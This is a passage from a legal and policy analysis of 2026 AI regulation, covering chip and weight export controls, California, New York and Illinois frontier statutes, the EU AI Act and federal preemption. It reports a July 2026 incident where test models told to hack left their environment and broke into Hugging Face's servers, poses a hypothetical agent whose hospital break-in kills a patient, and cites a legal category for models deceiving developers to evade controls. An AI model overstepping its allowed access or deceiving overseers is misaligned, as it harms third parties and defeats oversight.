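The refusal to enforce the Diffusion Rule also created confusion about an older control. Since 2023, companies had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm headquartered in China, wherever the firm operated. The Diffusion Rule had moved part of that requirement to a different section of the regulations, so exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance, issued more than a year after the press release, that confirmed it did.

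*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. The repeal took effect that day, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. The Diffusion Rule had been law for 22 months and, in the department's words, "has never been enforced".

Before the repeal, the law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case under the Act. A later administration would in theory have until October 2031 to pursue a developer that sent covered weights abroad without a licence in October 2026. The developer would say it had relied on the press release, and a court would probably be sympathetic.

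### Chips, weights and remote computing in late 2026

The November rule is usually described as tightening export controls, and for chips it mostly does. It came amid worldwide attention to chips reaching China illicitly, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security has the statutory job of running export controls, but according to its own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

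The main change concerns remote computing. The department had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in a third country. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

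Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. At their rated 16-bit speed, 760 H200s would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers well below frontier scale. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, are exempt.

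The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Ten months earlier, the department had loosened its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips at the H200's level going to China and Macau.

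| Transaction | Licence needed in December 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A developer ships H200s to its own data centre in Japan | Generally no | Japan is not a restricted destination |
| It ships them to a Malaysian cloud company | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five new countries |
| It ships them to its own data centre in Malaysia | No, with reporting | Exemption for American companies |
| A supplier sells H200s to a Chinese firm's Japanese subsidiary | Yes | The parent's headquarters decides |
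| A data centre in Japan starts renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI company | Yes | Above the remote computing threshold |
| A developer copies its closed weights to its servers in Japan | No | The weights control ended on 19 November |
| It sends the weights to a company on the Entity List | Usually | Most listings cover almost any item |
| It publishes the weights for anyone to download | No | Published material is outside the regulations |

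### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may soon write some chip controls into statute. In July, three export measures moved into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are, and the MATCH Act would press allies to copy American limits on chipmaking equipment.

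By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two texts. The remaining obstacle to the chip measures was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and expected to release a joint text within days. As of 4 December neither chamber had voted on that text.

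The measures seem likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. They would bar Nvidia for at least 18 months from selling China its Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200. The ban would be durable during that time because the department couldn't trade it away in a negotiation. After that, if Congress did nothing more, Blackwell sales would again depend on the department's regulations, which can change quickly.

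### What export law does for safety

Export law governs who obtains a chip or a model. It does not cover testing a model, monitoring it or deciding whether to release it domestically. A developer could skip every safety test, sell a model across the United States and still comply with export law. It could also publish the weights, the most dangerous kind of release because any government or criminal group could then obtain a copy. Even the Diffusion Rule covered only closed weights, so a developer could have avoided its licence requirement by publishing them.

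Even so, export controls arguably make developers guard their weights better. A company that needs a licence to move a file has to know where every copy is and who can open it. Civil liability doesn't depend on intent, so carelessness is expensive. The government can also attach conditions to a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the Diffusion Rule as a bargain in which foreign buyers who accepted safety and security measures would get the best American models and large clusters of chips. The voluntary commitments of 2023 also left less public evidence about weight security than about anything else they covered.

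The case against this is stronger for now. The security conditions applied to weights stored abroad, and most of the weights worth stealing are on servers in the United States. Export law mainly punishes people who send things. A developer whose weights are stolen by a foreign spy has generally exported nothing, so the law gives it little added reason to improve its security. Chip controls may make theft more attractive, since a rival that can't train a strong model has more to gain from stealing one, although it would still need chips to run it. The weights control was also withdrawn two days before companies had to comply with it.

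A later president could restore the control with as little procedure as it took to remove it. The department could put closed weights back on the list in a single notice, with security conditions attached, and companies would have no right to comment first. If the control covered deemed exports, it would also apply inside frontier developers' American offices, because they employ many foreign nationals. The president after that could take closed weights off the list just as quickly.

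## Statutes written for frontier developers

Export rules don't stop a developer from selling an untested model at home. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that covers the model itself. The three state laws require the largest developers to have the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul in 2024.

California enacted the first of the state statutes when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53 word for word. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives companies less discretion.

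### Thresholds, duties and penalties

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A developer that uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is covered, although neither stage alone reaches the threshold.

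The full duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk", and it adds safety duties for those models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

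| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Model size | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Revenue test for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
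| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly | No, though the Code generally expects outside evaluators |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | Relies on the EU's Whistleblower Directive |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Who can seek or impose it | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

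New York and Illinois also make large developers register and share the cost of supervision. In both states, a regulator can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day without going to court.

### A framework the developer writes and the state enforces

A large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company fails to follow its own framework.

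A developer might promise in its framework to run a biological weapons test on every new model, then release one without it. To enforce SB 53, California's attorney general would only have to show that the framework promised the test and the company skipped it. A state suing under consumer protection law would also have to argue that the promise mattered to people buying subscriptions.

The penalty is small, however. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes. A court judgment that a developer broke its own safety rules would probably harm the developer more than the penalty, by damaging its reputation and exposing it to other lawsuits.

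California also has no say over how demanding the framework is. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A framework with very high danger thresholds can therefore be lawful. New York's law is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe their approach "in detail". It also lets the new supervisory office add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

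Vague wording also makes a framework harder to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as high-risk for cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber capability came with long-range autonomy, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. To decide the claim, a court would have to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

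### Rewriting the framework

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. New York and Illinois have the same rule. None of the three laws requires advance notice or official approval, and none bars a company from weakening its framework. Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pause promise was therefore the kind of change SB 53 allows.

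A developer might try to use the 30 days to release a model under rules it has not yet published. It could adopt looser rules on 1 March, release a model under them on 2 March, and publish and explain them on 31 March. The attorney general could respond that the old framework was still the only published one on 2 March, and that the company broke it. No court has settled the question, so a careful company would publish its new rules before releasing the model.

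The company still can't drop any of the ten subjects, and it can't mislead people about its compliance, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. Its reasons for a change are also public, so customers, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers can compare versions.

In Europe, a developer that loosens its framework still has the same legal duties, because the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed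 the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

Signatories write their own frameworks too, but the Code requires them to always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. No state law would have prevented this, but by signing the Code a few months later, the company committed to assessing manipulation in Europe.

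A signatory must also give the Commission's AI Office its unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it. It promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, but the Commission can do its own evaluation of the model and order changes.

### One incident under four laws

In the earlier example, an AI agent broke into a hospital group's billing system. Here the hospitals are in the Netherlands, and the agent runs on a model sold in Europe and all three states. The developer learns of the break-in at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. In one version, the only harm is the $5 million loss. In the other, the agent also disables a ward's monitoring equipment and a patient dies.

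| Law | Whom the developer must tell | Only money lost | A patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | No report | By 16 March |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No report | By noon on 4 March |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | No report | By noon on 4 March |
| EU, for a Code signatory | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Probably by 6 March | Probably by 6 March for the break-in, and by 11 March for the death |

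If the agent is still inside the hospital's systems and more patients are in imminent danger, all three states also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state laws don't require the harm to happen within the state. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the test is whether the model was developed, deployed or operating in New York.

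The reporting deadlines also differ in when they start. In New York and Illinois, the period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a long internal investigation doesn't delay the deadline. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period began.

The "only money lost" column is mostly empty because the states define a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers:

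- death or injury from unauthorised access to model weights,
- death or injury from loss of control of a model,
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

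A $5 million break-in falls below all of these unless the agent also deceived its developer in that way. Even the death might not qualify, because the laws don't define "loss of control" and a developer could argue that its customer could have stopped the agent at any time.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested the definition. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, a local news site. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

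The narrow definition was partly a late compromise. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. These changes made the bill easier to pass, but the first left out the near misses from which a regulator could learn most.

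On 21 August, ten days before the legislative session ended, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. It wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the hospital one. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

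Even a reported incident may stay hidden from the public. All three states exempt the reports from public records requests and publish only anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have departed from their frameworks. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted information and must report any material departure from the law's requirements, with the reasons for it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the copy to the state.

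This is much stronger than the audit in the White House Accord, where the findings go to the company's own board. But the Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the developer followed a framework it wrote itself, so a company with a weak framework could earn a clean report. Auditors also have few agreed standards for this work, so the first reports will probably vary a lot in depth.

California considered a similar rule. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly, but the enacted version does not require them. In September 2026 the state separately created a system for recognising AI auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). That could make an audit duty easier to add.

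Employees may learn of a skipped test before an auditor does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

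The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The criticism is fair, though "illusion" goes a little far, because California's general whistleblower statute still protects an ordinary engineer who reports a violation of the law. The gap affects engineers outside the safety team who report something dangerous but legal, and contractors, who do some of the testing.

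Illinois copied the ban on retaliation and the anonymous channel. It left out the rule that makes the company prove its reasons, the award of legal fees to employees who win, and their right to ask a court for a quick order against the company. The Illinois act doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry a fine and bars private suits for violations, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's final law has no whistleblower section. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers reports of AI Act violations, including those by contractors, but it works through national law, so it should help an employee in Dublin more than one in San Francisco.

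### Colorado's AI Act and the power to amend

Each of the three states can amend or repeal its own law, and Colorado shows how this can happen before a law ever applies.

In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, which covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring, housing and health care, not frontier models as such. He had "reservations" about it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies had until February 2026 to comply. Attempts to rewrite the Act in 2025 failed, but legislators moved the deadline to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the Act, so the 2024 version will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

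Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act removes the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It keeps transparency and documentation duties and gives consumers rights when automated tools materially influence a decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement had broad bipartisan support, and Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act, also sponsored the replacement.

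The two-year wait probably made the repeal easier, because companies had time to lobby against costs they hadn't yet paid, and no Coloradan had yet used the rights the Act promised.

New York narrowed its frontier law similarly, but faster. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole text with one close to SB 53. It dropped the release ban, cut the fines and set the law to take effect on 1 January 2027. No later version restored the ban, which was the only rule in any of the three states that would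 have stopped a release.

SB 53 looks safer from repeal. It took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and its main duties match what most large developers already did, so those companies would gain little by fighting it. The Illinois law has strong support, having passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. But its audits don't start until 2028, which gives companies the whole 2027 session to ask for a delay, and the shortage of qualified auditors would give legislators a defensible reason to agree.

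The federal government can also weaken the state laws, mainly through preemption and lawsuits. It can weaken SB 53 by contract as well, because that law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a contract forbade the developer to disclose an incident involving a classified system, the contract would override the reporting duty without any action by Congress or a court. The New York and Illinois laws have no such clause.

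All three laws also let a developer meet the incident reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved, even if the standard is only guidance. If the federal standard stops being equivalent, California and New York must withdraw their approval, which restores the state duty. The White House Accord wouldn't qualify because it doesn't require companies to report incidents to the government.

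### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. Some developers may still have broken it, since the reports are confidential and the attorney general doesn't usually announce investigations. California's November suit against OpenAI shows the state is willing to go to court, but the claims reported in the press rest on older law with larger potential penalties.

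In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market. On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No fine against a model provider had been reported by early December.

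The Commission's capacity is a bigger worry than its legal powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. It is unclear whether the reporting duty covered that incident, because the models were in internal testing and the Act mainly governs models on the European market.

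### What EU law adds when Washington changes course

Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement by executive order, but he can't revoke the EU's AI Act. The Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. These companies generally release the same models in the US, so the tests they run to comply also give them some information about the risk to Americans. The size of the possible fines gives them a reason to take the tests seriously. A developer with $60 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.8 billion, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

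A developer can still avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. The Commission can also choose to enforce the Act leniently, as an American agency can, and the US government can press it to do so. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

The EU can also amend its own law, and it recently took only about six months to agree to postpone a large part of the AI Act. The Commission proposed a simplification package in November 2025, and the Parliament and member states reached a deal in May 2026. The package delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. It also bans, from 2 December 2026, systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse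 material. The safety duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them stayed on schedule.

The Code of Practice is easier to change than the Act, and the reporting deadlines in the hospital example come from the Code. The Act requires reports of serious incidents only "without undue delay". A company that withdrew its signature from the Code would still have to report incidents, but without a fixed deadline, and the Commission would have to argue about what counted as undue delay.

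## How federal law could displace state duties

Most of the durable duties described so far are state law: negligence, product liability, bans on deceptive practices, and the frontier statutes of California, New York and Illinois. The main threat to them is federal preemption, because Congress can displace the law of all fifty states with one clause, while a state legislature can undo only its own state's law.

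Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into express and implied forms. The last two rows of this table cover implied preemption.

| Kind | When it applies | How it might look for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Express | A federal statute or regulation contains words that override state law | "No state may enforce a law on the testing of frontier models" |
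| Field | Federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states | A federal licensing system covering every stage of training and release |
| Conflict | A company can't obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve | A state makes a company publish test results that a federal law keeps secret |

Courts have traditionally presumed that Congress did not mean to override state law unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly and in 2016 dropped it for clauses that expressly override state law. Judges interpret those clauses by their wording, without favouring the states. Congress can limit such a clause by adding a savings clause, which specifies the state laws that stay in force.

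### Injury claims in three Supreme Court cases

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst inside a heart patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed and approved that model before Medtronic could sell it. The federal statute on medical devices bars states from imposing any "requirement" that differs from or adds to federal ones. It doesn't mention lawsuits, but eight of the nine justices held that a duty enforced through damages is also a requirement, so the negligence and strict liability claims failed. Twelve years earlier, the Court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker, but the FDA had cleared that device through a quicker, less thorough procedure, which checked mainly that it resembled an existing device.

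*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) shows that a savings clause may not be enough to protect state-law claims from federal preemption. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had no driver's airbag. Kreindler's *The Future of Federal Preemption in Aviation*, a law firm's article, describes the federal rules then in force as requiring airbags in some cars but not all. The car safety statute's savings clause said that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt" a manufacturer from common-law liability. The Court held, five to four, that this clause protected Geier's claim from express preemption but not from conflict preemption. The Transportation Department had deliberately chosen to phase in a mix of safety devices, and a verdict requiring airbags would have obstructed that plan. In 2011 the Court let a family sue Mazda over a lap-only seat belt because the department had no comparable reason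 for wanting manufacturers to keep that option.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court sided with Diana Levine, who lost her hand and forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. Wyeth, the drug's maker, argued that a state jury could not demand a stronger warning than the one on the FDA-approved label. Six justices disagreed because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA approval. In 2006 the FDA had declared, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of a label preempts suits like Levine's. The Court gave that declaration no weight because the agency had reversed its long-held position without letting the states comment.

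A frontier developer can't yet make Medtronic's argument, because no federal agency approves AI models and the review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. If Congress created a power to approve or block releases, a developer whose model was approved could argue that no jury should reconsider the decision. Stronger federal review could therefore cause injured people to lose their claims, unless Congress included a savings clause that also covered conflict preemption.

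Car manufacturers' allies in Congress are trying to secure by statute the protection from common-law liability that Honda won in court. The House Transportation Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* would replace the words "does not exempt" in the clause at issue in *Geier* with wording that does exempt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in August, would bar common-law liability for failing to exceed federal car safety standards. One of its four sponsors is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also leads the main AI bill in the House. His AI bill contains no such clause, but a later Congress could add one with a single sentence.

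### Executive Order 14365

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over conflicting state law, and courts extend that priority to valid federal regulations. The clause doesn't mention executive orders, so an order displaces a state law only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power to do so.

*Executive Order 14365*, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, does not void any state law. Trump told officials to sue states, withhold grants and look for authority in existing statutes to preempt state laws until Congress passes a national standard.

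| Who | Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create a task force that only challenges state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not public in late April |
| Commerce Department | Make listed states ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Needs the list |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a reporting standard that preempts state laws | 90 days after the list | Needs the list |
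| FTC | Explain when section 5 preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July |

Two of the other tasks are delayed until the Commerce Department releases its list. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that the department still hadn't released it more than six weeks after the deadline.

**The funding conditions** apply to a $42 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to extend broadband. Listed states would lose access to the money left after they have paid for the networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Federal law limits such conditions: an agency can attach one only if Congress has allowed it, and courts require that states know the conditions when they accept the money.

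The order also tells every agency to consider a broader condition for its discretionary grants. A state that already has a conflicting AI law would have to promise not to enforce it while the grant lasts. Such a promise could stop enforcement of SB 53 without repealing it, because only California's attorney general can seek its penalties. The promise would not affect negligence law, which private people enforce. It's unclear whether a governor could make that promise for a separately elected attorney general.

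The FCC's power to displace state AI duties looks weak. Its main statute dates from 1934 and covers communication by wire and radio. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the commission had no power to impose net neutrality rules on broadband providers, and the statute gives even less support for power over the makers of AI models.

In the most specific document so far, a proposed policy statement, the FTC (2026) argued that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. It cited Colorado's AI Act as an example of a state law that seems to require such distortion, and called laws like it "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with a federal scheme. Colorado had replaced that Act seven weeks earlier. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) calls the Act "since-revised"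 and traces the FTC's theory to Trump's order.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC has framed the document as guidance. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued in its comment that the FTC can't preempt state AI laws that Congress hasn't displaced, and that judging the accuracy of AI output would violate the First Amendment. *Wyeth* supports EFF's argument about preemption. Although the FTC invited comments, which the FDA had failed to do in that case, the Court was also sceptical of an agency that announces preemption without power from Congress to decree it.

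Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would have little effect on the frontier statutes. SB 53, for example, doesn't require developers' models to give particular answers.

### What the courts have done

The attorney general's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), draws the task force's members from the department's leadership, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. It repeats the order's grounds for suing: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

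The first two grounds are weak against SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California law that in practice governs how farmers in other states raise pigs, so a state's AI law isn't invalid merely because it affects companies elsewhere. No federal regulation requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents, so none preempts the state requirements.

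The First Amendment is a more serious threat, and the order directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Elon Musk's X in its challenge to a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A frontier developer could argue that describing its view of catastrophic risk is also expressing an opinion. California would answer that SB 53 asks for facts about tests, thresholds and security. That answer works for most of the ten subjects a framework has to cover, but less well for how the company decides which risks are tolerable.

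Musk's xAI has brought the most prominent challenges to state AI laws. In March 2026 a judge denied its request to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Justice Department joined the company's next suit, against Colorado's AI Act, on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, attacking laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The department cites the executive order's policy in its complaint, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Jenner & Block found that the department doesn't argue that the Act burdens other states. An objection to diversity policy would be hard to use against SB 53, which doesn't regulate hiring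 or lending decisions.

Even without a ruling, the suit led Colorado to agree not to enforce the Act against xAI until the court decided the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block. xAI would file that request after the state finished writing its rules. Legislators replaced the Act in May. They had already tried to rewrite it the year before, so the lawsuit was probably one of several pressures.

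xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of people from ordinary ones. The state can seek $500,000 per violation. Constantin's (2026) *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* reports that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI, but on 4 September a federal judge refused an injunction. AI Challenge Watch's litigation tracker page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, attributes the refusal mainly to delay, because xAI waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue and asked for an emergency order three days before the ban took effect. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships favoured the state. He didn't decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day.

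Companies have had more success where a federal statute already contained a clause expressly overriding state law. In August 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento struck down a California law that required large platforms to block or label certain election deepfakes, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws. The frontier statutes are safer from that argument because they cover a developer's own conduct.

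### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws without replacing them. In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill. It would have restricted state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters' compromise of five years failed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed that December, days before Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

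The 2026 bills offer federal duties in return. They differ in whether states could demand more than the federal rule does. The AI LEAD Act, the product liability bill from Durbin and Hawley, would let them. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a March draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would limit state regulation of AI development while keeping some consumer protection powers.

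On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. Its main parts include plans for addressing risks before release, incident reports, and a statutory basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an explanatory document from Trahan's office described the three state frontier laws as "federalized", but that the draft itself did not distinguish this from preemption.

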